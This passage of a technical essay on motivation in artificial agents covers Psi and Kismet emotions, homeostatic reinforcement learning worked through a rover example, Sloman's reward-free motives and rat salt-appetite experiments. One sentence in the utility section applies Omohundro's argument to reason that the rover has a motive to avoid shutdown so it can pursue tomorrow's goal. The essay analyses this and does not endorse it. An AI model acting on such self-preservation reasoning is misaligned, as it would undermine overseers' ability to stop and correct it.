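| Joy | The agent has satisfied a need | High | Strong pleasure signal |
| Bliss | The agent has satisfied a need | Low | Strong pleasure signal |

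By this account, the rover on the ramp is angry only if it treats the gravel as an obstacle to act against. An emotion in MicroPsi is therefore a combination of modulator settings, needs and a situation.

Needs can also make agents aggressive when no one has designed aggression as a motive. Elkady describes Dörner's simulation of simplified Psi agents, called mice, that could bite each other. The mice had no drive to be aggressive and had a built-in reluctance to bite. They fought often when food and water were scarce, and fighting satisfied their need for competence. They fought little when food was plentiful, although their need for competence was greater because finding food took no effort.

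### Kismet's separate emotions

Other designers give each emotion a mechanism of its own. Cynthia Breazeal did this at MIT with Kismet, an expressive robot head about one and a half times the size of a person's. Kismet's behaviour is modelled on an infant's exchanges with a parent. Breazeal (2003), in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, describes its three drives:

- The *social* drive makes Kismet seek people.
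- The *stimulation* drive makes it seek things to interact with, such as colourful toys.
- The *fatigue* drive builds up while Kismet is awake and eventually makes it sleep, which brings all three drives back to their normal range.

Kismet's social and stimulation drives can each become under-stimulated or overwhelmed. If nobody is there, the social drive becomes under-stimulated, so Kismet looks for a face and its emotional state moves towards boredom and then sorrow. If someone comes too close or moves too fast, the drive becomes overwhelmed, so Kismet avoids the person and its emotional state moves towards distress.

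The emotions themselves are nine separate processes: joy, anger, disgust, fear, sorrow, surprise, interest, boredom and calm. They compete to control the robot. Suppose someone shakes a toy close to Kismet's face. The robot labels the event with three numbers on scales from −1250 to 1250. Arousal is 1200, valence (how pleasant the event is) is −1000, and stance (whether to approach) is −1000. Each emotion process then calculates its activation:

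activation = match with the event + fixed bias + persistence − decay

The activation of each emotion process in the robot Kismet depends on how well events and internal conditions fit that emotion. Persistence stops Kismet from flickering between emotions, and decay makes each one fade within seconds. The process with the highest activation determines Kismet's emotion. When an approaching toy makes fear the most active, Kismet first shows fear on its face, which gives the person moving the toy a chance to stop. If the toy keeps coming, Kismet closes its eyes and turns away.

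Kismet's anger, like the rover's, begins when it can't reach a goal. The delay produces negative valence and a withdrawn stance. As the delay continues, the stance shifts towards approach until the anger process wins and Kismet complains to the person. An engineer could delete this process without removing fear or sorrow. Psi has no anger process, and changing its arousal would affect all its emotions and its planning.

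Breazeal evaluated emotions separately because an earlier version of Kismet, which averaged all its inputs into one state, sometimes responded wrongly. When the robot was tired and someone threatened it with a toy, the low arousal from fatigue cancelled the high arousal from the threat, and Kismet did not try to escape. In the later version, each emotion process uses only the inputs that fit it, so fatigue no longer cancels the arousal from a threat. Psi's arousal avoids this problem because it adds up needs instead of averaging them.

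The two designs overlap. *Robot in Society* (Breazeal, 1999) describes synthetic emotions that also bias attention, motivation and learning, and Dörner's group gave Psi an animated face so that people could see its emotions. The main difference is that Kismet's emotions serve to help people understand the robot and adjust their behaviour, while Psi's are supposed to help the agent solve problems.

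### People and Psi on the island

Dörner's group tested Psi in a computer game called Island, in which the player controls a robot called James on an unfamiliar island. James runs on water and fuel such as hazelnuts. The player has to keep James running, protect it from damage and collect as many nuggets as possible. When Psi plays, James's needs become the agent's needs.

Dörner and Starker (2004) compared 20 people who played for two hours with 20 Psi agents that played for an equivalent time. The agents had different "personalities", or settings for how strongly needs affected their emotions. Across eight measures of behaviour, the canonical correlation between the people and the agents was .88. Elkady reports the same correlation for 20 people and 20 Psi agents and gives their averages.

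| Average per game | People | Psi |
|---|---|---|
| Successful moves | 267 | 327 |
| Failed moves | 351 | 297 |
| Places visited | 64 | 70 |
| Breakdowns | 4.45 | 2.85 |
| Objects approached | 292 | 258 |
| Successful manipulations of objects | 319 | 213 |
| Failed manipulations of objects | 277 | 241 |
| Nuggets found | 82 | 81 |

The two groups found almost the same number of nuggets, but the Psi agents successfully manipulated a third fewer objects and broke down about a third less often.

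The ordinary correlation between the two columns of averages is .93, but a high correlation does not require a close match. Anyone who can cope with the game will have a few breakdowns and a few hundred moves, so two competent players' profiles will look similar even if they play differently.

In Elkady's simulations, the correlation depended little on how closely the agents resembled particular people. The correlation of .88 was the lowest, even though Elkady had adjusted 14 settings by hand for each agent so that it would imitate one participant. Elkady also ran 20 copies of a single agent that imitated people who put nuggets first. Only six of the 20 participants had played this way, but the copies had a correlation of .92 with the whole group. Copies of an agent that put survival first had a correlation of .89, although they averaged 603 successful moves, more than twice as many as the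 people.

The statistic can also inflate the result. A canonical correlation weights the measures in each group so that the two weighted totals correlate as strongly as possible. With eight measures in each group and only 20 pairs of players, even unrelated random numbers would usually give a value above .9. Dörner and Starker do not explain how they set up the calculation, so it is unclear how much this affected their result.

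In *PSI plays "island"* (1999), Detje compared people with Psi by having 29 people play for an hour and running Psi 19 times. Even matching scores would not show that people and Psi work in the same way.

| Average per game | People | Psi |
|---|---|---|
| Places visited, out of 45 | 31.1 | 29.4 |
| Nuggets collected, out of 80 | 39.0 | 41.8 |
| Objects approached | 161 | 150 |

The results are similar, but Psi changed location much more often and manipulated far fewer objects than people did. People tended to examine what they could already see, while Psi moved on to find something new. The averages Elkady reports differ in the same direction, so later versions of Psi had not removed this difference.

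The game's design also makes similar scores more likely. *„Insel“*, Detje's German description of the game, says a central requirement was that both people and Psi be able to manage it without help.

In an experiment published by Bartl and Dörner in 1998 and summarised by Elkady, 19 people and 19 Psi agents ran a simulated laboratory that produced energy from sugar beet. Their average scores did not differ significantly, but Psi could not match the most successful people. Bartl and Dörner attributed this to people's ability to change how they planned, which Psi lacked because it had no language or self-reflection.

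MicroPsi also covers more than has been tested. Frank Ritter, the series editor for Bach's book *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* (2009), writes that its models are "not presented as validated cognitive models" but as explorations of possible architectures.

### Do the modulators help?

Even if Psi is not an accurate model of people, it could still show that emotions are useful to an agent. To test this, Dörner and Starker fixed arousal and resolution at a medium level in the same 20 Psi agents. The agents still had needs, but those needs could no longer change these two modulators.

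The fixed agents did much worse. They had more breakdowns (t = 7.96) and found fewer nuggets (t = 14.62). The t value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error. With 20 agents in each group, these values correspond to very large differences of about 2.5 and 4.6 standard deviations. The fixed agents also manipulated far fewer objects successfully (t = 20.33), failed more often when they tried (t = 2.71) and made fewer successful moves (t = 2.92), although they visited more places (t = 3.05). The numbers of failed moves and objects approached did not differ significantly. Hille had earlier made the same change to a forerunner of Psi and also found that the agents with emotions generally did better.

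Dörner and Starker conclude that modulation makes an agent more flexible by adapting its behaviour to its uncertainty and competence. Their experiment shows that the modulators matter in this program, but not that they have to vary, because Dörner and Starker tested only one fixed setting, medium, which may have been a poor one.

The size of the differences makes this more likely. If the averages Elkady reports are for the agents with working modulators, the t values imply that the fixed agents found only about 10 nuggets each, compared with 81, and successfully manipulated about 40 objects, compared with 213. The fixed agents wandered over the island but did little at the places they reached. One constant that is wrong for the environment can make a program fail this badly, for example by making its perception too coarse to recognise useful objects.

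One of Elkady's simulations suggests that less modulation doesn't have to be so harmful. Its agents had weights of 0.1 for arousal and 0 for resolution, and averaged 99 nuggets and 5.2 breakdowns. If these weights control how strongly needs affect the modulators, the agents collected plenty of nuggets with very little modulation, though they broke down more often than the individually tailored agents. But they also gave nuggets a higher priority and differed in other settings, so this is only weak evidence.

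A fairer test would compare the normal Psi agents with agents that use the best fixed setting. The experimenters could find that setting by trying all 25 combinations of five arousal levels and five resolution levels on one set of islands, then run the comparison on new islands. If the normal agents still did better, that would show that changing the settings during the game helps.

That would leave open whether the changes have to follow the agent's needs. To find out, the experimenters could record the arousal and resolution of one agent throughout a game and impose them on another. The second agent's settings would vary just as much, but the changes wouldn't follow its own needs. The experimenters could also hold arousal and resolution constant one at a time to find out which one caused the damage, since the original experiment changed both.

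## How can an agent compute its own reward from its needs?

A Psi agent receives a pleasure signal whenever one of its needs moves towards its set-point. Homeostatic reinforcement learning similarly rewards the agent at each step by the amount its total drive falls, which gives standard learning algorithms a number to maximise. Designers choose the needs and set-points, and the agent learns which actions meet those needs.

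*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) developed the method as a theory of animal behaviour. Theories of bodily regulation explained what an animal has to keep stable, but not how it learns where to forage. Defining reward as a fall in drive lets reinforcement learning explain how the animal learns this, and also explains where the reward comes from, which reinforcement learning had taken as given.

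### From deficits to reward

The total drive d combines the deviations of all the needs from their set-points:

d = (Σ |set-point − state|^m)^(1/n)

The reward for a step is the drive before it minus the drive after it. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, choose exponents with m > n > 1. (The 2014 paper has the same formula with the two letters swapped.)

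Take m = 3 and n = 2, and suppose the rover is 6 units short of fuel and 3 short of water. Its total drive is √(6³ + 3³) = 15.59. Two units of fuel cut the fuel deficit to 4 and the drive to √(4³ + 3³) = 9.54, so they earn a reward of 6.05. The same two units earn different amounts in other conditions:

| Fuel deficit | Water deficit | Drive before | Drive after | Reward for two units of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
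| 6 | 3 | 15.59 | 9.54 | 6.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.35 | 5.29 | 2.06 |
| 6 | 9 | 30.74 | 28.16 | 2.58 |
| 0 (full tank) | 3 | 5.20 | 5.92 | −0.72 |

Fuel is worth about three times as much when the fuel deficit is 6 as when it is 3. A severe water shortage cuts the value of fuel by more than half. In Clarion, by contrast, a water shortage doesn't change the strength of the fuel drive, and the fuel and water drives compete only when the agent selects a goal. When the tank is full, extra fuel pushes the rover past its set-point and lowers its reward. Claims that set-points make agents safer are based on this property.

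These effects depend on the exponents. With n = 1, the needs would add up, and thirst would not change the value of fuel. With m = n and fuel as the only need, the drive would equal the deficit, so a unit of fuel would earn the same reward in a nearly empty tank as in a nearly full one. The formula has no weights, so the units of measurement affect how much each need counts. For example, measuring water in half-litres instead of litres doubles its deficit.

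The formula also makes an agent averse to risk. For the rover in the first row, a guaranteed two units of fuel are worth 6.05. A depot that supplies four units half the time and nothing otherwise is worth only 4.84 on average, because the last units of a large delivery reduce the drive less than the first. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent choosing between two compartments with the same average supply of energy, and it learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

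### Why this reward keeps needs near their set-points

An agent that maximises reward could, in principle, neglect its needs for long periods and collect a large reward at the end. Discounting rules this out as the best plan when a steadier one is available. Call the drive at successive steps d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on. The total discounted reward is:

(d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + …

Every drive after d₀ appears twice, as a cost when the agent arrives at it and as a discounted gain when the agent leaves it. For d₁, the two terms add up to −(1 − γ)d₁. Collecting all the terms in this way gives:

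total reward = d₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γ^t d_(t+1)

The agent can't change d₀, its drive at the start, and 1 − γ is positive, so the policy that earns the most discounted reward also has the smallest discounted sum of future drives.

Suppose the rover starts with a drive of 10. Over three steps, it can refuel at once, which takes its drive to 2, 2 and then 0, or finish some mapping first, which takes its drive to 12, 12 and then 0. With γ at 0.9, refuelling at once earns a total discounted reward of 9.62, and mapping first earns 7.72.

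Without discounting, both plans earn exactly 10, because all the intermediate drives cancel, leaving only the starting drive minus the final one. The rover would have no reason to avoid a detour that nearly emptied its tank, as long as it eventually refuelled. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk, where every climb can be offset by a later descent, and suggest that it explains why animals discount the future at all. The preference also weakens as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the gap between the rover's two plans shrinks from 1.90 to 0.20, so making an agent more far-sighted also gives it less reason to keep its needs steady along the way.

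The equation has no term for breaking down. If the rover stops for good, its later rewards are all zero, the same as if its deficits had stayed constant. When those deficits would have kept growing, the rover earns more total reward by breaking down than by carrying on. A designer who wants it to keep going in such conditions has to add a penalty for breakdown.

### The link to reward shaping

Designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, at the risk that the agent will pursue the bonuses instead of the task. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that one family of bonuses is harmless. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and add this bonus at each step:

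γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state, so they can't change which policy is best.

Yoshida and colleagues point out that the homeostatic reward is related to this result. If the potential is the negative of the drive, the shaping bonus is d − γd′, where d′ is the drive after the step. The homeostatic reward is then the bonus minus a small penalty:

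d − d′ = (d − γd′) − (1 − γ)d′

Only the penalty affects which policy is best, so an agent that received a negative reward proportional to its drive at every step would have the same best policy. At γ = 1 the penalty is zero and only the bonus remains, which also shows why the method needs discounting.

The bonus can still make learning easier, because it responds immediately to an improvement. A rover that refuels from a deficit of 6 to one of 4 gets a positive reward, whereas a rover that is only penalized for its drive still gets a negative reward, though one closer to zero. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several definitions of the reward and found that the difference in drive performed best.

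This distinction matters when designers combine needs with a task. If they add d − γd′ to the rover's mapping reward, the rover may learn faster, but its best policy is still the one that maps the most. Adding d − d′ does change the best policy, but at γ = 0.99 the change is equivalent to a penalty of only 1 per cent of the drive at each step. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty that grows as battery level and mission time leave their desired ranges. Its agents search for a hidden target, and the penalty steers them towards routes that use less battery and time. The penalty has fixed bounds so that an urgent need doesn't destabilise learning.

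*Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) notes that a shaping bonus also has to cancel out over any cycle of states. The homeostatic reward does this when there is no discounting, so a rover with a full tank gains nothing by draining it and filling it again. With discounting, the rover loses slightly, because the penalty for draining comes before the reward for refilling. If the reward were instead one point per litre taken on, the rover could earn more by burning fuel to make room. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), which extends the method to agents that act in continuous time, cites an experiment by Yoshida's group in which a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour.

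### What agents learn from it

#### Acting before a need arises

Animals often correct a deviation before it happens, which Hull's theory had trouble explaining. In a 1980 experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, rats received a distinctive cue each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance, although doing so moved them away from the set-point at first.

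Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with 500 simulated agents. After the cue, each agent either started a warming response or did nothing, and the ethanol arrived an hour later. The reward for each choice was the discounted fall in drive over the next 24 hours. Warming up early carried a small penalty but prevented a larger drop in temperature, so the agents learned to do it. The simulation supplied the warming response, so the agents only had to learn when to use it.

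The same foresight can lead an agent to make one need worse for the sake of another. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, where a rise in temperature helps the body fight an infection and so reduces the total deviation over time. The needs can also affect the agent's ability to act. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) calls a body vulnerable if it becomes harder to look after as its condition declines. A rover whose motors weaken as its battery runs down would therefore have to recharge earlier than if its motors stayed at full strength.

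#### Avoiding dangerous extremes

An agent that learns by trial and error might have to reach a fatal state to discover that the state is bad. Keramati and Gutkin argue that their agents avoid this. In a simulation with one need, an agent started 30 units from the set-point and could move one unit up or down at each step. At first it moved at random, but each step away from the set-point brought a punishment that made the same step less likely next time. In a million steps it never went more than 40 units from the set-point.

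However, when they ran 100,000 agents for 1,500 steps each, one got as far as 61. A fatal limit at 50 would have killed at least that agent. The simulated world was also easy to survive in, because the agent could undo any step and its level never fell by itself, whereas a rover that drives 20 kilometres into a desert can't recover the fuel it has burned.

#### Misjudging what satisfies a need

Food takes time to digest, so an animal that waited for its drive to fall would have trouble working out which action had helped. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste to estimate the food's effect on the drive and computes the reward from that estimate. This fits a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a new key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered it directly to the stomach. The proof that reward-seeking keeps needs stable holds only if the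 estimate is correct on average.

They model the appeal of very palatable food as a fixed bonus T, added to the reward from the fall in drive. Simulated agents settled at the set-point when given ordinary food and above it when given the palatable kind. If the drive is the square of the deficit and each portion supplies K units, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set-point by T/(2K). For example, giving the rover a bonus of 8 for each two-unit portion of fuel would have the same effect as raising its set-point by two units.

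#### Whole-body movement

Early simulations had few states and actions. In *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) set out to scale the method up with deep learning, in which a neural network computes the policy from many inputs. The agents in this line of work sense their surroundings, the position of their bodies and their internal levels, and they control their movements directly. They learn whole-body movement because they need it to reach food, although the designers do not reward it for its own sake. According to the continuous-time paper, Yoshida's group also added a penalty that depends on the body's posture and movement, so the reward does not come from needs alone.

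Yoshida and colleagues list versions of this approach that learn from images and one that runs on a physical robot. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to eating over long periods.

Cos, Cañamero and colleagues tested a related design with a different formula in *Hedonic Value*. Their simulated agent had levels of nutrition, stamina and restlessness, and the value of each outcome depended on its current internal state. The agent started from random internal states and had to learn sequences of behaviour that returned it to a satisfied one. Making value depend on internal state sped up learning and made the agent's behaviour more stable.

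Such an agent may be harder to adjust than the smooth formula suggests. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) reports that changing a set-point can suddenly switch the best behaviour from one strategy to another. For example, if an engineer raises the rover's fuel set-point a little, the rover might stop exploring and stay near the depot.

The method also needs a set-point for everything it rewards. Keramati and Gutkin named social contact and novelty as rewards their theory did not yet cover. The formula rewards the rover for exploring only because certainty is one of the rover's needs.

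### One learner or one for each need

An agent that adds all its needs into one drive has a single learner, which has to work out how every action affects every need. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared this agent with one that has a separate learner for each need. Each learner estimates the value Q of every action for its own need. The agent adds up the estimates for each action and usually takes the action with the highest total.

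Both designs were tested in a grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent could see only the nine squares around it. All four internal levels started at 0.5, had a set-point of 5 and fell by 0.004 at each step, so an agent that stayed at one resource would satisfy one need while the other three levels kept falling. Each agent had a single run of 30,000 steps to learn. The two designs had the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million.

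The agent with separate learners needed much less deliberate exploration. Learning agents usually start by acting at random and gradually stop. The single learner improved as Dulberg and colleagues lengthened this random period, up to 10,000 steps. With a random period of only one step, the agent with separate learners did as well as the best single learners, or better. Each learner's choices also give the other learners experience. When the water learner dominates, for example, the agent goes to the water, and the fuel learner learns what is there. This agent also reached stable levels sooner, while the single learner overshot its set-points at first.

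Dulberg and colleagues tuned the discount factor for the single learner and used the same value for both designs, so the choice shouldn't have favoured the separate learners. But the value was only 0.5, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth of an immediate one. The results may not hold for agents that plan further ahead.

Halfway through another experiment, the researchers fixed the level of one of the four needs at 20, far above any level the agents had encountered. The separate learners kept the other three needs stable, but the single learner did not, and it showed no clear recovery over the remaining 15,000 steps.

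The two designs also had different rewards, so this result does not show that separate learners cope better with change. The single learner's drive was the square root of the sum of each deviation raised to the fourth power. A level stuck 15 units from its set-point adds 50,625 to that sum. If one other need is off its set-point and the remaining two are at theirs, reducing its deviation from 2 to 1 earns a reward of only 0.03, compared with 3 if the stuck level were at its set-point. The separate learner for that need still earns 3, because its reward ignores the other needs. The same formula that makes a thirsty rover value fuel less made the single learner nearly indifferent to the three needs it could still satisfy. A fairer test would give the single learner the sum of the four separate rewards.

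The same team's longer paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports simulations in a wider range of environments. Agents with separate learners again explored without being made to, coped better with changing environments, and continued to meet their needs well as the number of needs increased. The paper attributes the last two advantages to the extra exploration and to more efficient representations of the world.

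Adding up the learners' estimates can still lead to bad choices. Suppose the rover reaches a fork. The left road leads to a second fork, where it can collect fuel worth 10 or water worth 10, but not both. The right road leads to a depot with fuel worth 6 and water worth 6. The fuel learner's estimate for the left road is based on choosing fuel at the second fork, and the water learner's is based on choosing water, so both estimates are 10. They add up to 20, compared with 12 for the right road, so the rover goes left and collects only 10.

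Mahajan and Seymour demonstrate the flaw with a two-step choice between juices. The true values of going left and right are 3.5 and 4.5, but the method that Dulberg and colleagues used scores both at 5, so the agent chooses between them at random. In Mahajan and Seymour's alternative, each learner allows for some randomness in later choices instead of assuming that every one will be the best for its own need. The agent then combines the learners' estimates with a soft maximum, which gives more influence to higher values. Mahajan and Seymour prove that the resulting policy is optimal if the agent's overall reward combines the separate rewards in the same way. The proof does not cover Keramati and Gutkin's reward, the fall in total drive, because it combines them differently.

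Their method also collected more reward than the others they compared it with in a four-room grid world with three goals, where the goal that counted changed every 1,000 episodes. The agents had a long time to adjust to each change, whereas a rover's priorities shift whenever it burns fuel or fills a tank.

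## Can an agent have motives that do not work through reward?

Homeostatic reinforcement learning ties reward to an agent's needs, but the agent still learns what to do by predicting and collecting reward. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, Sloman (2009) argued that motives don't have to work through reward, although many researchers assume they all do. An agent has a reward-based motive because it expects a benefit, whereas an architecture-based motive comes from a mechanism in the agent's design, whether or not the agent gains anything from it.

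### A design without reward

Sloman's minimal agent can perceive events, make plans and act. One mechanism copies descriptions of recently perceived events into a store of desires. Another selects a desire and passes it to the planner, which looks for a way to make the event happen. The second mechanism can choose at random, without weighing costs and benefits.

Suppose the rover worked like this and saw a stone roll down a slope. "A stone rolls down the slope" would go into its store of desires. If the rover selected that desire, the planner might propose nudging another stone over the edge. The rover would record the results and learn from them which stones roll and how hard to push them. It would have to predict what its actions will do, but not how good the result will be, and no signal would mark success as good.

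Like a built-in drive, the copying mechanism works during every task and before any training. It isn't strictly a drive, however, because it doesn't arise from a need. The rover has no deficit that grows while the store is empty, and it doesn't become satisfied however many stones roll.

The design shows that an agent can act and learn without reward, but not that it will act sensibly. A rover that copied every event would also have a motive to repeat rockslides, so its designers would have to restrict what it copies. They could also give it several mechanisms of this kind. *A proposal for a study of motive processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) holds that people have many independent sources of motives, so no single top-level goal explains everything they do.

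Copying an event into the store is a kind of reflex, since perception triggers it automatically. Most familiar reflexes, such as blinking, produce a movement, but this one produces a motive. Sloman prefers this kind because it leaves the agent more flexible. A rover that automatically pushed every stone it saw would do so even when it was low on fuel or another rover was below. If seeing a stone only made it want to push, it could wait, refuel first or find another method.

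Such a mechanism can exist because it is useful, even if the agent never seeks the benefit, receives it or represents it as a reward. Young animals that repeat what they see may learn things that later help them find food. If this helped their ancestors leave more offspring, evolution could have preserved the tendency, although an animal playing with a stone doesn't know this and may die before the knowledge helps. A robot's mechanism can likewise benefit its designers. Engineers might want the rover to study stones to help the next mission, which will land after the rover has stopped working.

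### Is this reward under another name?

An economist could reply that Sloman's agent does maximise something. If an agent can rank any two options and its preferences are never circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), an observer can give each option a number, such as how many options rank below it. The agent will then always choose the available option with the highest number. If the rover prefers rolling stones to mapping, and mapping to idling, the observer can assign these activities utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the rover's choices will maximise utility.

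The mathematics is correct, but it describes the rover's behaviour and not the mechanism that produces it. The observer works out the numbers from the rover's choices, and nothing inside the rover has to correspond to them. The numbers also change when the rover sees something new. Rolling a stone might have no utility until a stone rolls past, and the highest utility a moment later. To predict that change, the observer has to know about the copying mechanism. If the rover selects its desires at random, its choices may not fit any fixed ranking. The observer could still assign a utility of 1 to whatever the rover does at each moment and 0 to everything else, but could do the same for the stone.

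*A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior* makes a similar complaint about psychology, where theories often name a motivation without explaining how it generates behaviour.

A better reply is that the planner has to detect when the desired event has happened, and a designer could call that signal a reward. Whether the name fits depends on what the signal does. In reinforcement learning, reward makes the choices that led to it more likely, while the signal in Sloman's design only ends the current plan. An engineer could test which kind of signal a rover uses by fixing it at zero. A rover that had learned to push stones for reward would gradually stop, while Sloman's rover would keep pushing because it would never get the signal to end its plan.

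Berridge and Aldridge distinguish decision utility, which shows in what an individual chooses, from the utility it predicts, experiences or remembers. Any consistent chooser has decision utility. Reward-based theories also claim that decision utility comes from predicted reward, and Sloman rejects that claim.

The utility description is still useful for some purposes. Omohundro's argument about self-protection requires only that a system choose effective means to its goals, so it could apply to Sloman's agent too. The rover has a reason to avoid shutdown tonight if it plans to roll a stone tomorrow and its planner looks far enough ahead.

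### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Animal experiments can test a narrower claim, that a built-in need can create a motive without new reward learning. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats in a chamber with three retractable metal levers. One lever, accompanied by a sound, signalled a squirt into the rat's mouth of 9 per cent salt solution, which is about three times as salty as seawater and disgusted the rats. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, signalled a squirt of sugar solution, and the third lever signalled nothing. The rats got the squirts regardless of what they did. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sugar lever but retreated from the salt lever.

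The researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their response to the other two levers did not change. The rats had only ever found the strong salt disgusting, so they could not have been acting on a pleasant memory of it.

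Later that day, the rats tasted the strong salt solution again and showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any earlier day. That night they drank about 21 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with less than 3 ml in their normal state. Once their sodium returned to normal, the lever repelled them again, though less strongly than before, even though their last taste of the strong solution had been mostly pleasant. This second reversal is weaker evidence because the rats could drink the weaker solution while their appetite faded and could have learned from doing so.

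Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the sugar training may have helped by making levers in general seem worth approaching. But that would not explain why the rats kept ignoring the lever that signalled nothing.

### How a bodily state can change a learned value

An agent that relies on stored values could not do what the rats did, because its value for the salt lever would stay negative until it tasted salt while short of sodium. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) raises this objection to the earlier model in *A computational substrate for incentive salience*, which explains "wanting" through learned predictions of reward. Incentive salience is their term for a cue's power to attract an animal and make it want the associated reward.

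In their own model, the body's current state changes the effect of a cue without changing the value in memory:

wanting(s) = f(r, κ) + γV(s′)

Here r is the learned reward associated with the cue, and V(s′) is the learned value of what comes next. The factor κ represents the current bodily state. It is 1 when the state is the same as in training, above 1 when an appetite is stronger and below 1 when it is weaker. The function f either multiplies the reward, giving κ × r, or shifts it, giving r + log κ.

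Suppose the salt lever has a learned reward of −1.3, a value from the researchers' simulations, and nothing of value follows it.

| State factor κ | Multiplying: κ × r | Adding: r + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| 5 | −6.5 | +0.3 |

Multiplying the lever's negative value makes the lever more repulsive as the appetite grows, while adding to that value eventually makes it attractive. Zhang and colleagues therefore use addition when a cue changes from bad to good or the reverse, and multiplication when only its strength changes. Multiplying by a negative number would also reverse the sign, but it would reverse the order of similar options too. If three salt solutions had values of −1, −2 and −3, the worst would become the best.

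Each appetite has its own κ, so a need for salt doesn't make the sugar lever more attractive. The salt lever's value in memory stays the same, so the lever can become repulsive again when the need ends. Zhang and colleagues also cite recordings from the ventral pallidum, a brain region involved in reward. In sodium-depleted rats that had not yet tasted salt in that state, neurons there fired at least as strongly to a sound associated with salt as to one associated with sugar. However, the model has no independent measure of κ, and its designers choose between adding and multiplying according to the kind of change they want to explain, so it describes a reversal better than it predicts when one will happen.

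The sodium appetite affected only the salt lever, so the rats must have learned that this lever predicts salt, not merely something bad. Dayan and Berridge (2014) conclude in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the cue calls up the identity of the outcome, and the body's state then determines its value. The experiment is therefore evidence against explanations that rely on stored values alone, but not against all explanations based on reward. A homeostatic agent could behave like the rats if it predicted how much sodium the squirt would supply and calculated how far that would reduce its current drive.

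Studies of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning and motivation, are also consistent with motives that work through reward. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a drive function to a standard learning agent to model how dopamine responses depend on both the taste of salt and the need for it. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, found that squirts of salt solution produced appetitive behaviour only in sodium-depleted rats. In the rats that reached satiation, dopamine release fell sharply just before this behaviour did. These results are consistent with a reward signal that changes with the body's need. Sloman's stronger claim, that a motive can arise without a reward signal, still rests on his design argument.

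### Why some needs act at once and others have to wait

Rats don't always adjust so quickly. *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*, an essay comparing the salt result with older research, describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the experimenters later tested them thirsty, with both devices disconnected, the rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Rats that had already drunk the sugar-water while thirsty strongly preferred the lever. The essay suggests that the delay before the taste matters. The salt squirt came the moment the lever withdrew, whereas the rats in the older experiment had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap.

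An experiment by Balleine and colleagues supports this. Hungry rats learned to perform two actions in sequence for a food pellet. When tested sated, they performed the second action much less often than hungry rats did, but the first just as often. Only rats that had eaten the pellets while sated before the test also performed the first action less often.

Dayan's *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2001) proposes a model that accounts for both the immediate and the delayed effects of a change in an animal's needs. The model predicts the value of a situation by two routes, one hard-wired and one learned. The hard-wired route assigns value to outcomes such as food according to the animal's current needs, and cues that predict those outcomes can come to trigger it in their place. This route contributes more when the outcome follows the cue sooner, so a change in need immediately alters the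 value of cues and actions close to the reward. The value of more distant ones depends mostly on learning.

For choosing between actions, Dayan uses the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the rover takes a good route worth 10 half the time and one worth 0 the other half. V is then 5, and the good route has an advantage of 5. Once the rover always takes the good route, V rises to 10 and the advantage falls to zero. Dayan treats this as a habit forming. Because V includes the hard-wired route, a need can still strengthen or weaken the habit immediately.

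A robot could benefit from the same division. Suppose the rover has learned to avoid ice because its wheels slip there, and its water tank runs low for the first time. If its designers had built in the fact that ice supplies water, nearby ice could become attractive at once. A rover with only learned values would first have to collect some ice by chance. But the hard-wired mechanism would do little to send the rover to a distant glacier, which would take learning or planning. Dayan's model keeps reward throughout, and the hard-wired evaluator supplies it.

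### Committing to a goal

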